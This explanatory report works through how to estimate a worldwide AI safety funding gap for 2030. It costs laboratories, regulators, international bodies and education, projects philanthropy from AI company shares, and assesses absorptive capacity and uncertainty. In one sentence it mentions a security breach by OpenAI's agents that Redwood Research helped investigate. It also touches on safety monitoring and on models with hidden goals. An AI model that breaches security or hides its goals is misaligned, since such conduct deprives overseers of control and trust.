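| Research | Ten laboratories | $480–700 million |
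| Regulation | Three offices | $369 million |
| International cooperation | Scientific panel and verification agency | $262 million |
| Education and engagement | School and adult courses, ten citizens' assemblies | $341–377 million |
| **Total** | | **About $1.5–1.7 billion** |

The range is misleadingly narrow because it reflects only uncertainty about laboratories' computing and the price of assemblies. Teaching 100 million pupils instead of 10 million would add $2.9 billion and nearly triple the total. Including the whole global fund could almost double the original total. If automated research works and each laboratory buys ten times as much computing, research alone would cost about $1.8 billion.

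### Where these sums go wrong

Estimators often leave out work that others currently do for free. Several governments host the IPCC's scientific support units, and two other UN bodies pay for its two most senior posts. The IPCC's budget of 10.4 million francs is therefore less than the work costs. Free help can also end, and for 2026 the IPCC proposed paying 300,000 francs for administrative support that the World Meteorological Organization had previously donated.

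Estimators can find missing costs by going through a similar organisation's accounts line by line, including the notes on donated staff and buildings. They can also ask someone who has run such an organisation to describe an ordinary year, because people who plan a laboratory tend to remember the researchers and forget recruitment, security and legal advice. Donated work should be priced on its own line, so that readers can see how much more funding the programme would need if the donor stopped.

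Unit costs taken from small projects tend to be too low. Apart Research's task force cost $200,000, but a philanthropic grant for an urgent six-month project may not cover the full cost of a permanent testing team. Unit costs can also rise as a programme grows. One laboratory can hire 50 good researchers at the current salary, but ten laboratories hiring at once would probably have to offer more.

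Actual spending is better evidence than budgets, which can be too high as well as too low. The IPCC budgeted 830,000 francs for its February 2025 session but had recorded 625,000 in spending by the end of June, a quarter less, although some bills may have arrived later. An estimator should use final accounts from several organisations, show the range, and estimate the cost of the last unit hired as well as the first.

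Some funders write their goals to fit a budget. Astralis and Macroscopic set aside around $10 million for work on middle powers and then invited proposals, most of them for between $100,000 and $2 million. That is a normal way to run a grant round, but it doesn't show that middle powers need $10 million of such work. The UN's fund aims to help "a cohort of countries" and to help some of them advance further "as appropriate", which is loose enough to fit almost any sum between $1 billion and $3 billion.

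To guard against this, the estimator should write down the outcome, including the number of countries or developers it covers, before anyone mentions a sum. A different team can then price it. It also helps to ask what would be lost with half the money and gained with twice as much. If the planners can't name a task that would disappear or a country that would go without, they probably started from the total.

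A sound costing doesn't guarantee funding. From January to mid-2025 the IPCC received 1.2 million francs and spent 2.9 million, drawing on savings for the difference. IPCC (2026) describes reduced staff travel, a frozen post and a letter asking governments for more money, even though the IPCC's members had approved a detailed budget.

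## Projecting available money and usable capacity to 2030

Most of the money that could pay for these programmes in 2030 is still in Anthropic and OpenAI shares that belong to a few founders, the companies' employees and one foundation.

Extending a past growth rate is therefore a poor way to project funding. Philanthropic funding for AI safety grew by about 68% a year from 2017 to 2025, from the $9 million counted in 2017 to Manifund's figure of $566 million. Five more years at that rate would give $7.5 billion in 2030. But funding more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, and four more years at that rate would give $212 billion, about a third of the $617.2 billion that Americans gave to all charities in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Coefficient Giving alone accounts for nearly half of the 2026 increase, so the growth rate mostly reflects one funder's decision to give more. A projection has to be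 based on individual donors' fortunes instead.

### From shares to grants

PierreChuzeville's model, published in July 2026, does this in stages:

money for strict safety = gross wealth × share turned into cash × yearly payout rate × share for strict safety

A last stage compares the result with what the field can use well in that year.

The gross wealth of $310.7 billion consists of the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($221.5 billion), the Anthropic founders' charitable wealth ($78.3 billion) and Anthropic employees' charitable wealth ($10.9 billion). Only the first two count towards the headline result.

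The second stage is converting shares to cash, since a laboratory can't pay salaries with shares that can't be sold. In the base case, the foundation and the founders can both start selling on a large scale in 2028. This one assumption raises the model's yearly funding from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. Funding then stays almost flat until 2035.

The payout rate matters because a donor can sell shares, put the money in a foundation and leave it there for decades. The strict safety share then excludes money for medicine, animal welfare and the donors' other causes. After all these stages, the Anthropic founders provide $3.68 billion a year, or 4.7% of their pool, and the OpenAI Foundation provides $3.17 billion, or 1.4% of its much larger pool. The rates at each stage are multiplied together, so halving any one halves the result, and different combinations can produce the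 same 4.7%. For example, the founders could sell half their shares, pay out 20% a year and give 47% of that to safety, or sell all their shares and pay out 10% a year with the same safety share.

The model's final stage estimates that the field could responsibly use only $0.92 billion of the $6.84 billion in 2028. Unused money builds up to about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field can first absorb a full year's funding in 2033.

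| Year | Money available | Amount the field can use well |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $6.84 billion | $0.92 billion |
| 2030 | About $6.84 billion | $2.0–2.3 billion |
| 2033 | About $6.84 billion | At least $6.84 billion |
| 2035 | About $6.84 billion | $14.86 billion |

The capacity figure for 2030 is interpolated between 2028 and 2035. Steady growth of 49% a year gives $2.0 billion. A $20 billion backlog implies slightly faster growth in the early years, which gives $2.3 billion. Either way, the field could use about a third of the available money.

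The model's starting point is probably too low. It starts from $0.22 billion of funding in 2025, well under half of Manifund's total of $566 million, and Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $0.92 billion to AI safety in 2026. The model's capacity in 2028 is 4.2 times its 2025 funding. Applying the model's multiples to Manifund's total instead gives a capacity of about $2.4 billion in 2028 and $5.2–6.0 billion in 2030, and reduces the backlog to $8–9 billion.

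This higher version fits 2026 better, but some of the difference in the baselines may come from a narrower definition of safety, in which case scaling everything up would be a mistake. Funders can also hand out more than a field can use well, so a billion dollars of commitments doesn't prove that the field has the capacity to use it.

### The $370 billion estimate

The model is partly a response to Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated in May 2026 that AI wealth would create about $370 billion of philanthropic assets and $37–100 billion of giving a year. The two estimates of gross wealth nearly agree. Ransohoff assumes Anthropic's employees will contribute $60 billion, and using that figure in PierreChuzeville's model raises its total to $359.8 billion.

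The yearly figures differ because Ransohoff's covers every cause. Its lower end, $37 billion, is 10% of the assets. Reaching $100 billion would take a payout of 27% a year, or much larger assets. The $6.84 billion for strict safety would be 7–18% of Ransohoff's range, which isn't an unreasonable share for donors who made their money in AI. Quoting the full $37–100 billion as money for AI safety would therefore overstate it at least fivefold.

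People who work in philanthropy doubt that so much giving will happen. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy*, wouldn't rely heavily on the figures because of how the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, has turned out. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compares the excitement to earlier waves, including one over the tens of billions of dollars in donor-advised funds, which hold money already set aside for charity. Within AI safety, the Navigation Fund, a foundation backed by the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived.

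### What has changed since July

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest stock market debut in history, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). None of that is philanthropic money. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private sale, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), and will presumably spend most of it on its business. The listing matters for donors because their shares now have a public price and a market to sell them in.

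That price is well above the one in PierreChuzeville's model, where each percentage point of the company that the founders own adds $326 million a year to safety funding. Their $3.68 billion a year therefore corresponds to a stake of about 11%. The model's $78.3 billion pool implies that the company was worth roughly $870 billion if the pool includes only the 80% of their wealth that the co-founders have pledged to give away, or about $690 billion if it includes the whole stake. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, puts the valuation at listing at $1.5 trillion. At that valuation, the founders' contribution would be $6.4–8.0 billion a year and the model's total $9.5–11.1 billion, or somewhat less after allowing for the new shares.

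The founders' money might also come sooner than 2028. Insiders usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell, which would still allow large sales in 2027. But they may sell slowly, because selling a lot at once can lower the share price and weaken their control of the company.

The OpenAI Foundation's actual giving is much smaller than the figure in its row of the model. By late September 2026 it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out nearly $200 million, according to press reports cited by Manifund. Its target of $1 billion in a year counts approved agreements rather than payments. Fortune (2026) reported that a $40.5 million round in December 2025 went to community nonprofits for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. Little of that would count as strict safety.

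In the model, the foundation would have to give $3.17 billion a year to strict safety alone. Its AI resilience grants, at more than $130 million, are about 13% of its one-year target. If that share stayed the same and all of the grants counted as strict safety, the foundation would have to give away about $24 billion a year in total, or 11% of its pool. It could give that much, and the share going to safety could rise, but it has publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team.

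Coefficient Giving is a separate source of money, because the model's headline figure includes only Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026. In September it launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said "we have basically no idea" how large Coefficient might become. For 2030, it seems reasonable to assume $1 billion a year for AI safety from Coefficient's existing donors, and to count any money it receives from Anthropic's founders only once.

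### If AI shares fall

Anthropic's shares reached $114.99 on their first day, then fell 28% within two weeks to close at about $82.79, just under the $83 offer price. That closing price follows from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), which reports that the shares rose 10.98% the next day, 4 December, to close at $91.88. In the July model, a lasting fall of 28% would reduce the founders' giving by about $1.0 billion a year, nearly twice the field's total philanthropic funding in 2025.

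The model's two sources would probably fall together. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) describes Anthropic as a widely used proxy for AI investment in general. The table applies the same fall to both sources' July figures and adds $1 billion from Coefficient.

| Lasting fall in AI shares | Money available in 2030 | Usable, at the model's capacity | Usable, at the higher capacity |
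|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7.8 billion | $2.0–2.3 billion | $5.2–6.0 billion |
| 30% | $5.8 billion | $2.0–2.3 billion | $5.2–5.8 billion |
| 50% | $4.4 billion | $2.0–2.3 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 80% | $2.4 billion | $2.0–2.3 billion | $2.4 billion |

If the model is right about capacity, even an 80% crash in share prices would leave enough money for everything the field can use well in 2030. Spending would depend more on share prices if the field could use more money well, and at the higher capacity such a crash would cut spending by more than half.

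The table is probably too optimistic about severe crashes. Donors who have just lost most of their wealth may give away a smaller share of what remains. Coefficient's main donors made their fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also develops AI, so a crash could also reduce the $1 billion. A backlog wouldn't help much if donors kept it in AI shares, because it would lose value in the same crash. Donors could protect it by selling the shares early and holding the proceeds in bonds, but they would miss any further rise.

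The money would also come from the companies the field is supposed to watch. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is starting to depend on AI companies' valuations. This isn't quite true yet. Stan's main example, Redwood Research, helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's agents, but its $36 million grant came from Coefficient, whose money comes mostly from Facebook shares. If the model is roughly right, it would be true by 2030, because Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation would supply most of the field's money.

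### People who can use the money

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount it can spend in a year before the value of what it buys drops sharply. A field can always spend more, for example by doubling salaries, but that may only move the same researchers between employers.

The most obvious limit is the number of researchers. At the costs of the example laboratory in the previous section, $5.2–6.0 billion would pay for roughly 3,700 to 6,300 researchers and their computing. MATS, one of the field's main training programmes, began with five fellows and now takes around 100 per cohort. By its own count, more than 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security. At that rate, three cohorts a year would supply about 960 people by the end of 2030. Other programmes also train people, and laboratories can hire from industry, but most of the researchers would have to come from sources that don't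 yet supply them.

MATS accepts 4–7% of applicants, which means 1,400 to 2,500 people apply for each cohort of 100. Plenty of people want to enter the field, but there are too few experienced researchers to supervise them, and more funding can't quickly produce people with ten years of research experience.

Managers and founders are scarce for similar reasons. BlueDot Impact grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and plans to reach about 50 within another year. When an organisation grows that fast, most of its staff are new and its leaders spend a lot of time hiring. Large grants make this problem worse. Only 43 grants the size of Resolution's $160 million would use up $6.84 billion, but each would need a team that can run an organisation that large.

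Computing power is easier to buy, because a laboratory with the money can rent chips within days. It therefore limits how much funding can be used mainly through its price and through access to the newest models. Using more computing power also requires more people to design experiments and interpret the results.

### People who can give it away

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, March 2026) estimates that only 30–60 full-time-equivalent people worldwide do the core work of investigating and recommending AI safety grants. Hazell, who had just left Coefficient for the Astralis Foundation, calls this a low-confidence estimate made in 20 minutes. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in related roles raises it to 70–90. If the 30–60 split Manifund's 2026 total equally, each would direct $31–62 million.

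Manifund's own staff figures add up to about 140, but they include operations and communications staff. Coefficient has 43 people on its AI-focused grantmaking teams, so the number of grantmakers is probably now near or above the top of Hazell's range.

Hazell regularly saw proposals at Coefficient that were plausibly good enough to fund but were rejected or waited too long because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient also paused an open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff to seek out projects themselves. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, says a new AI grantmaker there would probably move over $30 million in the first year and plausibly over $100 million. He adds that without the hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

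On those figures, giving away $5.2–6.0 billion in 2030 would take roughly 173 to 200 grantmakers at $30 million each, or 52 to 60 at $100 million each. About as many as the second range exist today, so the shortage depends on how large the grants are. A grantmaker can investigate one $100 million laboratory in much less time than a thousand projects at $100,000 each. But relying on large grants favours organisations that are already big. MATS itself started with a $250,000 grant, when it was a student side project.

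Nearly everyone making this argument works for a funder or receives money from one. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, which discloses this. Coefficient's grantmakers have a reason to think their jobs are important, though they also have direct experience of turning down projects for lack of time. Favaloro, another Coefficient grantmaker, agreed when it was still called Open Philanthropy that it had too few people to assess technical safety grants. But Favaloro also said that when staff looked for the opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. If that is still true, hiring more grantmakers to read applications won't help much, but hiring people to recruit founders might.

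Funders can't expand quickly without mistakes, either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its 2026 main round after planning for $14–28 million. The chief executive of the company that runs the fund said the process caused confusion and delays, and that some applications the fund's evaluators had recommended didn't go forward. Funders can also add capacity by using part-time evaluators. The fund already gives about 40 people budgets of $400,000–500,000 each for quick grants, but these budgets total only about $20 million.

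### Buying research from AI

AI agents might remove many of these limits. A laboratory that can't find 50 more researchers could instead buy the equivalent work from an AI company and have it start the same day. *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor of Forethought, discusses why spending philanthropic money on AI labour could be valuable during very rapid AI progress. Resolution already plans to do this, and AI leads a growing part of Anthropic's research. A model of capacity based on the number of trained people could be out of date well before 2030.

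How much AI can increase a team's research output depends on the work that people still have to do. Suppose researchers need 30% of a project's time to choose the question and check the results, and AI does the other 70% almost instantly. The team can then finish at most 3.3 times as many projects (1 ÷ 0.3), however much it spends on AI. If checking for subtle AI mistakes raises the human part to 50% of the original time, the team can finish at most twice as many.

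The model's capacity for 2030 becomes $6.8–7.7 billion in the first case and $4.1–4.6 billion in the second. So AI labour could nearly remove the bottleneck three years early if checking is quick, but only if each project still costs as much as before. If AI makes projects much cheaper, the field will produce more research but won't be able to spend as much money, and the funding it needs should also fall.

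Some safety research is easy to check. A computer can verify a formal mathematical proof, and a team can rerun a test that shows a model leaking passwords. A claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to check, because a mistaken analysis and a correct one may look equally convincing. Money for AI labour should therefore go first to research that is easy to check.

AI can also create work for funders. Project Tailwind automatically filters out proposals that appear to be written by AI, presumably because it expects many of them. An AI system could help grantmakers compare budgets or find similar projects, but would be less useful for judging whether a founder is honest or can manage people.

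### Government money

Government spending needs its own projection, because it depends on budgets and elections more than on share prices. The safest projection has separate lines for money a legislature has approved, money that would continue if nothing changed, and money that has only been proposed.

Very little funding has been approved for 2030. Britain's budget for its AI Security Institute can be read as covering either three or four years. If it covers four, it provides £60 million a year until March 2030, so the three months that fall in calendar 2030 account for £15 million, or about $20 million. If it covers three, it provides nothing for 2030. The American testing centre's $10 million was for fiscal 2026.

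Assuming that current levels continue gives a more useful number. The British institute would have £100–140 million a year, including the October 2026 promise, and the American centre would have up to $10 million. The total is about $143–196 million a year at $1.33 to the pound. That total excludes research programmes such as AI Forge, which funds US university work on understanding and controlling AI. Its current awards are for about $1.5 million over one year, so they will have ended long before 2030.

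Laws are better evidence of future spending than political speeches, but weaker than budgets. Illinois's law will make large developers pay for audits from 2028, so a projection for 2030 can include those fees unless the state repeals the law. If a law requires an agency to inspect AI models but gives it no more money, it should raise the estimate of funding needed but not the estimate of expected spending.

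Berger told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. If they pay much less than AI companies and can't raise salaries, doubling their budgets could leave them with unfilled posts. An estimator should check whether an institute spent its last budget before assuming it can spend a larger one.

### If 2030 is too late

Some forecasters expect AI as capable as the best human researchers in 2027 or 2028. If they are right, a plan to fund the field properly by 2030 could deliver the money after the most important decisions have been made. In the July model, the field uses about $14 billion from 2028 to the end of 2032, but only $0.92 billion (6%) of it in 2028. The rest would come too late to influence how companies build and release the first such systems.

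Money would still be useful afterwards, since people would have to monitor these systems, respond to accidents and write rules for them. It might buy much less safety, though. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 40% chance that highly capable AI arrives before 2029, and that a dollar spent in 2030 would then do a tenth as much good. The expected value of that dollar is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64

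If the dollar were invested in 2027 at 7% a year, it would grow to $1.23 by 2030, which raises the value to about 0.78. The funder should therefore spend the dollar in 2027, even on a project 20% less valuable than the one it would fund in 2030. Both the 40% and the tenth are invented, and a funder who thinks early arrival is very unlikely would conclude that it should wait until 2030.

Short timelines also change which projects make sense. Training new researchers takes years, so a funder who expects highly capable AI in 2028 would do better to expand existing teams, buy computing and AI labour, and fund work on specific tests or laws that can be ready in time. In that case, the relevant figure is the funding needed in 2027, and most of the money has to come from funders who already have cash, such as Coefficient.

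If the forecasts are wrong and such AI takes until 2035 or later, the slow growth in the model is less of a problem. Funders can save money while the field trains researchers and managers, and 2030 becomes a reasonable checkpoint on the way to full absorption in 2033. Spending everything by 2028 would then look like a mistake, because it would fund weak projects and leave less money for later, when more good people are available.

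Timelines and share prices are also linked, because investors value AI companies highly partly in expectation of rapid progress. If progress is slow, the field will have more time to use money but may have much less of it, while fast progress could make donors far richer just as the time to spend the money runs out. A projection that combines slow progress with today's share prices therefore probably overestimates the money available. Any projection for 2030 should also be accompanied by a separate one for 2027.

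## Calculating the 2030 gap, with its uncertainty

Subtracting the projected funding from the need is simple once both cover the same things. The estimate below is worldwide and mostly strict in scope. It covers money paid out during 2030, in 2026 dollars, and excludes work inside AI companies from both the need and the funding. The need is the cost of the example programmes, which range from laboratories to school courses.

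For philanthropy, the low case assumes that giving stays at the low count for 2026, about $1.1 billion. The middle case is $2.15 billion, roughly what the field could use in PierreChuzeville's model, and the high case is $5.6 billion, from the version of that model with a larger starting point. Manifund lists this money by funder, not by category, so the split is an assumption. In the table, 60% goes to the kinds of laboratories counted in the need, 3% to public education and 1% to international cooperation. The table leaves out the other 36% because it pays for things the need doesn't include, such as training programmes and policy groups.

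Funders' own plans wouldn't make the split much more reliable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to put $2–4 million into one of its three 2026 tracks but recommended $31 million. There is even less evidence for international cooperation, where the Packard Foundation's $150,000 for scientists' dialogues in 2026 is one of the few itemised grants.

The earlier count of government money listed the British and American testing institutes under research. But the funding needed for regulation includes money for testing models, so the table moves half of the institutes' budgets to regulation. The figure for other regulators' spending is a guess.

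All figures are in millions of dollars, and a minus sign means a surplus. The low gap is the low need minus the high spending, and the high gap is the high need minus the low spending.

| Category | Item | Low | Middle | High | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Need | 480 | 590 | 1,780 | Ten laboratories (assumption); the high case buys ten times the computing |
| | Expected spending | 730 | 1,380 | 3,460 | 60% of philanthropy and half the institutes' budgets (both assumptions) |
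| | Gap | −2,980 | −790 | 1,050 | |
| Regulation | Need | 120 | 370 | 740 | One, three or six offices (assumption) at $123 million each |
| | Expected spending | 100 | 140 | 200 | Half the institutes' budgets, plus $25, $50 or $100 million from other regulators (both assumptions) |
| | Gap | −80 | 230 | 640 | |
| International cooperation | Need | 10 | 260 | 410 | UN panel; then a verification agency; then a tenth of the global AI fund at its largest (assumption) |
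| | Expected spending | 10 | 20 | 60 | 1% of philanthropy (assumption) |
| | Gap | −50 | 240 | 400 | |
| Education and engagement | Need | 40 | 360 | 3,240 | Courses for 750,000, 10 million or 100 million pupils, plus adult courses and assemblies (assumptions) |
| | Expected spending | 30 | 60 | 170 | 3% of philanthropy (assumption) |
| | Gap | −130 | 300 | 3,210 | |
| **All four** | **Gap, counting shortages only** | **0** | **770** | **5,300** | |

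The table treats the projections as 2026 dollars. If the $2.15 billion is in 2030 dollars instead, it is worth about $1.9 billion in 2026 dollars, assuming 3% annual inflation. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, also recommends allowing for prices that move differently from general inflation, as salaries and computing costs may.

### Why a surplus in research can't cover the rest

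In the middle case, regulation, cooperation and education are $770 million short between them, but a research surplus hides this shortage in the totals. The four needs add up to $1,580 million and the expected spending to $1,600 million, which leaves an overall surplus of $20 million. The shortage and the research surplus nearly cancel by coincidence, because of the assumed split, but any large research surplus would hide some of the shortage.

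The calculation should set each surplus to zero before adding the categories together, because a surplus in one category doesn't automatically reduce a gap in another. For example, a foundation's grant to a laboratory doesn't pay a government inspector. Donors could close the gaps in cooperation and education by moving $540 million from the research surplus, but that would be a new decision, and expected spending assumes there won't be any.

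The research surplus means only that funders will probably pay for more than ten laboratories, which may not be all the safety research the world needs. The surplus is also fragile. The UK government recommends calculating a "switching value", the point at which a changed assumption reverses the conclusion. Here, the surplus disappears if each of the ten laboratories costs $138 million instead of $59 million. Buying about seven times as much computing would raise the cost that far, and Resolution, the new laboratory whose grant was used to check these costs, hopes to buy even more.

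### Why the extremes aren't a likely range

The bottom row runs from nothing to $5.3 billion, with a central figure of about $770 million, but the low figure is unlikely because it requires low need and high spending at the same time. If each of those had a 5% chance and they were independent, both would happen together in one case in 400. On the same assumptions, all four needs would be at their low ends together in one case in 160,000.

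The *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, warns against adding up a percentile of each component's cost to get the same percentile of the total. A component's 80th percentile is the cost it has an 80% chance of staying within. The sum of the components' 80th percentiles is higher than the total's 80th percentile, and the sum of their 20th percentiles is lower than the total's 20th.

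Adding up the middle values causes a different problem, because the total can be too low. In an example from GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, the most likely costs of the parts of an order for 32 drones add up to $2.47 billion, but the order has only about a 15% chance of costing that little. Software is the main reason, since its most likely cost is $35.5 million per drone and it could cost $52.5 million, but it is unlikely to cost much less than $32.3 million. The estimates for education are even more lopsided, at $40 million (low), $360 million (middle) and $3,240 million (high), so the average outcome for the whole table is probably well above $770 million.

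The ranges may also leave out whole sources of uncertainty. GAO's *Conduct Risk And Uncertainty Analysis* gives the example of a US programme to build icebreakers. The Navy modelled how the cost of designing and building the ships might vary, but ignored operation and disposal, which made up about 75% of the lifetime cost. The table has a similar weakness, because it varies the number of regulatory offices but not the cost of each one.

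Planners also tend to underestimate costs. The UK government tells its officials to correct for this "optimism bias" by raising cost estimates according to how far similar projects overran. AI safety has few finished projects to compare with, and the generic percentages in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* come from a 2002 review of large public procurement, which is a poor match for a research laboratory. If every programme in the table cost 20% more than planned (an invented figure), the middle gap would rise from $770 million to about $970 million.

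### The chance of a shortage

A probability is often more useful than a low and a high figure. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below uses invented inputs that are larger than the ones in the table. Need has a median of $10 billion and a 90% range of $3–33 billion. Supply has a median of $5 billion and a 90% range of $2–12.5 billion.

Both amounts follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Neither amount can be negative, and each is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. GAO finds that total costs tend to have this shape because large overruns are more likely than large underruns.

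A 90% range covers 3.29 standard deviations of a bell curve, so the spread of each logarithm is

need: ln(33 ÷ 3) ÷ 3.29 = 0.729

supply: ln(12.5 ÷ 2) ÷ 3.29 = 0.557

There is a shortage whenever need divided by supply is more than 1. The logarithm of that ratio also follows a bell curve. Its middle is ln(10 ÷ 5) = 0.693, and if need and supply are independent, its spread is

√(0.729² + 0.557²) = 0.917

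Zero is therefore 0.693 ÷ 0.917 = 0.756 standard deviations below the middle. About 78% of a bell curve lies above that point, so need exceeds supply in about 78% of cases.

Median need exceeds median supply by $5 billion, but the average gap is about $7.2 billion because need can be very high and supply can't fall below zero. Roughly 90% of outcomes lie between a surplus of $5 billion and a shortage of $28 billion. Subtracting opposite ends of the need and supply ranges gives a wider range, from a surplus of $9.5 billion to a shortage of $31 billion, but a surplus that large has only about a 1% chance of occurring.

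Need and supply probably aren't independent, though. Fast AI progress could make the dangers more urgent and also make donors' AI shares more valuable. With a correlation of *r*, the spread becomes

√(0.729² + 0.557² − 2 × r × 0.729 × 0.557)

| Correlation between need and supply | Chance that need exceeds supply |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 75% |
| 0 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 81% |
| 0.6 | 88% |

Positive correlation between need and supply makes a shortage more likely here, because the median need is twice the median supply and supply is less likely to catch up if the two rise and fall together. The correlation could also be negative, for example if a government turned against regulation, cut its safety budget and left more work for everyone else. GAO cites a US defence handbook that recommends a default correlation of 0.3 between parts of a cost estimate when there is no data. That default wasn't designed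 for need and supply, but it is a reasonable first value to test.

Ignoring correlation between the parts of the need makes its estimated range too narrow. If salaries rise everywhere, for example, laboratories and regulators both cost more, which makes very high totals more likely.

Overconfidence probably matters more than correlation in this example. According to GAO, experts identify at best 70% of the possible range of outcomes, and one remedy is to treat their lowest and highest figures as the 15th and 85th percentiles. If the ranges for need ($3–33 billion) and funding ($2–12.5 billion) are treated this way, the chance of a shortage falls from 78% to 68%, and the 90% range for need widens to about $1.5–67 billion.

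The full table has no such short formula, because a surplus in any category counts as zero. A computer can instead draw a random need and a random amount of spending for each category, add up the shortages, and repeat this thousands of times. It should draw total philanthropy once per round and then split it among the categories. Otherwise a round could use a high philanthropy total for one category and a low total for another, which is impossible.

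### Which assumptions move the gap most

A sensitivity analysis changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the result. GAO advises against adding and subtracting an arbitrary percentage, because the resulting range reflects only the percentage the estimator chose. The ranges below come from figures established earlier.

| Rank | Assumption | Change tested | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Method of deriving need | Jones's model with all costs counted at a 1% risk, or 1% of US GDP | $0 to about $308 billion |
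| 2 | Company spending | Left out of both sides, or included with a third of Anthropic's research computing as the need | $0.8–4.4 billion |
| 3 | Scope | Without education, or with the whole global AI fund at $1.5 billion a year | $0.5–2.3 billion |
| 4 | Share prices | No fall, or a lasting 80% fall | $0.8 billion either way |

The method of deriving need affects the gap far more than the other rows do, so it has to be chosen first. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* converts Jones's shares of GDP into $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States alone. With a need that large, whether philanthropy provides $1 billion or $6 billion barely changes the gap. The top of the range also isn't divided among the four categories, so nobody could use it to decide how many inspectors to hire.

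Company spending can change the estimated gap in either direction. Counting it as supply without adding companies' own safety work to the need would increase the research surplus and leave the $770 million shortage unchanged. The amount companies spend is also very uncertain. Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If that means 300 people at $600,000 each, they would cost $180 million a year, much less than the $644–784 million of computing that Anthropic's safety work may use.

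The total also depends on what counts as safety computing. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the computing it covers, or $200 million for every $1 billion (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A strict count might exclude some of that. Growth makes a projection to 2030 harder still. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If safety kept its share, one more year at that pace would raise safety computing to $2.6–3.1 billion, while four more years, instead of one, would multiply it by 256, which is too large an increase to be a credible estimate.

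Share prices affect the gap least because, in the middle case, even an 80% crash leaves as much money as the field can use. At the higher capacity, the same crash raises the gap from about $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion. Share prices would matter much more if the need were $10 billion.

The number of pupils isn't one of the usual headline assumptions, but teaching 100 million of them would cost an extra $2.9 billion, which would rank this assumption between company spending and scope. A sensitivity analysis can't show what happens when several assumptions change together, so it should accompany a probability calculation rather than replace it.

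### Money wanted, money usable and money in the right place

People use "funding gap" for at least three different shortages, and more donations would fix only one of them.

One gap is the difference between the money wanted and the money available, and an appeal for more donors makes sense only if this gap exists. Philanthropists could have about $7.8 billion available for strict AI safety in 2030 if share prices hold, against a middle estimate of $1.6 billion needed, so on those figures this gap doesn't exist. If the need is 1% of US GDP, the gap is about $300 billion.

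Another gap is the difference between the money available and the money the field can use well. In the middle case, $7.8 billion is available and $2.15 billion is usable, which leaves about $5.7 billion without enough people and projects to fund. At the higher capacity, about $2.2 billion would be left over. The field needs more managers, grantmakers and organisations to narrow this gap, which more donations would only widen.

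The last is the difference between the total and what reaches neglected work. In the middle case, regulation, international cooperation and education need $990 million and get $220 million, while research gets more than the need listed in the table. Donors can close part of this gap by changing what they fund, but closing most of the shortage in regulation requires a legislature to approve a budget.

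Good projects can also go unfunded within a single category. grantmaking.ai, a small programme run under Manifund, received 581 applications in its first round and gave $1 million to 33 of them. Reviewers had endorsed 91. If all 33 were among those, 58 endorsed projects got nothing from the round. Funding them at the same average of about $30,000 would have cost $1.8 million, roughly 0.1% of what Manifund expects philanthropic funders to give in 2026.

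## Checking whether a published gap figure can be relied on

Most people who need a funding gap figure will use a published one instead of calculating their own. Seven checks catch most serious errors. Checking where the figure came from comes before asking whether the field could use that much money, because there is little point in asking that about a figure nobody can trace.

1. Trace each number to whoever first produced it. Five articles that all took a figure from the same blog post are one source.
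2. Check that the need and the spending cover the same activities, countries and year, in the same prices.
3. Look for money counted twice, especially where a total mixes funders with the organisations they fund.
4. Ask what the need would buy. "$3 billion for regulation" should come with a number of offices or inspectors.
5. Ask whether the field could use the money by then, given how many researchers, managers and grantmakers it has.
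6. Look for a range, and check what it varies. A range that varies salaries but not the number of staff is too narrow.
7. Note who made the estimate and what they would gain from a large or a small gap.

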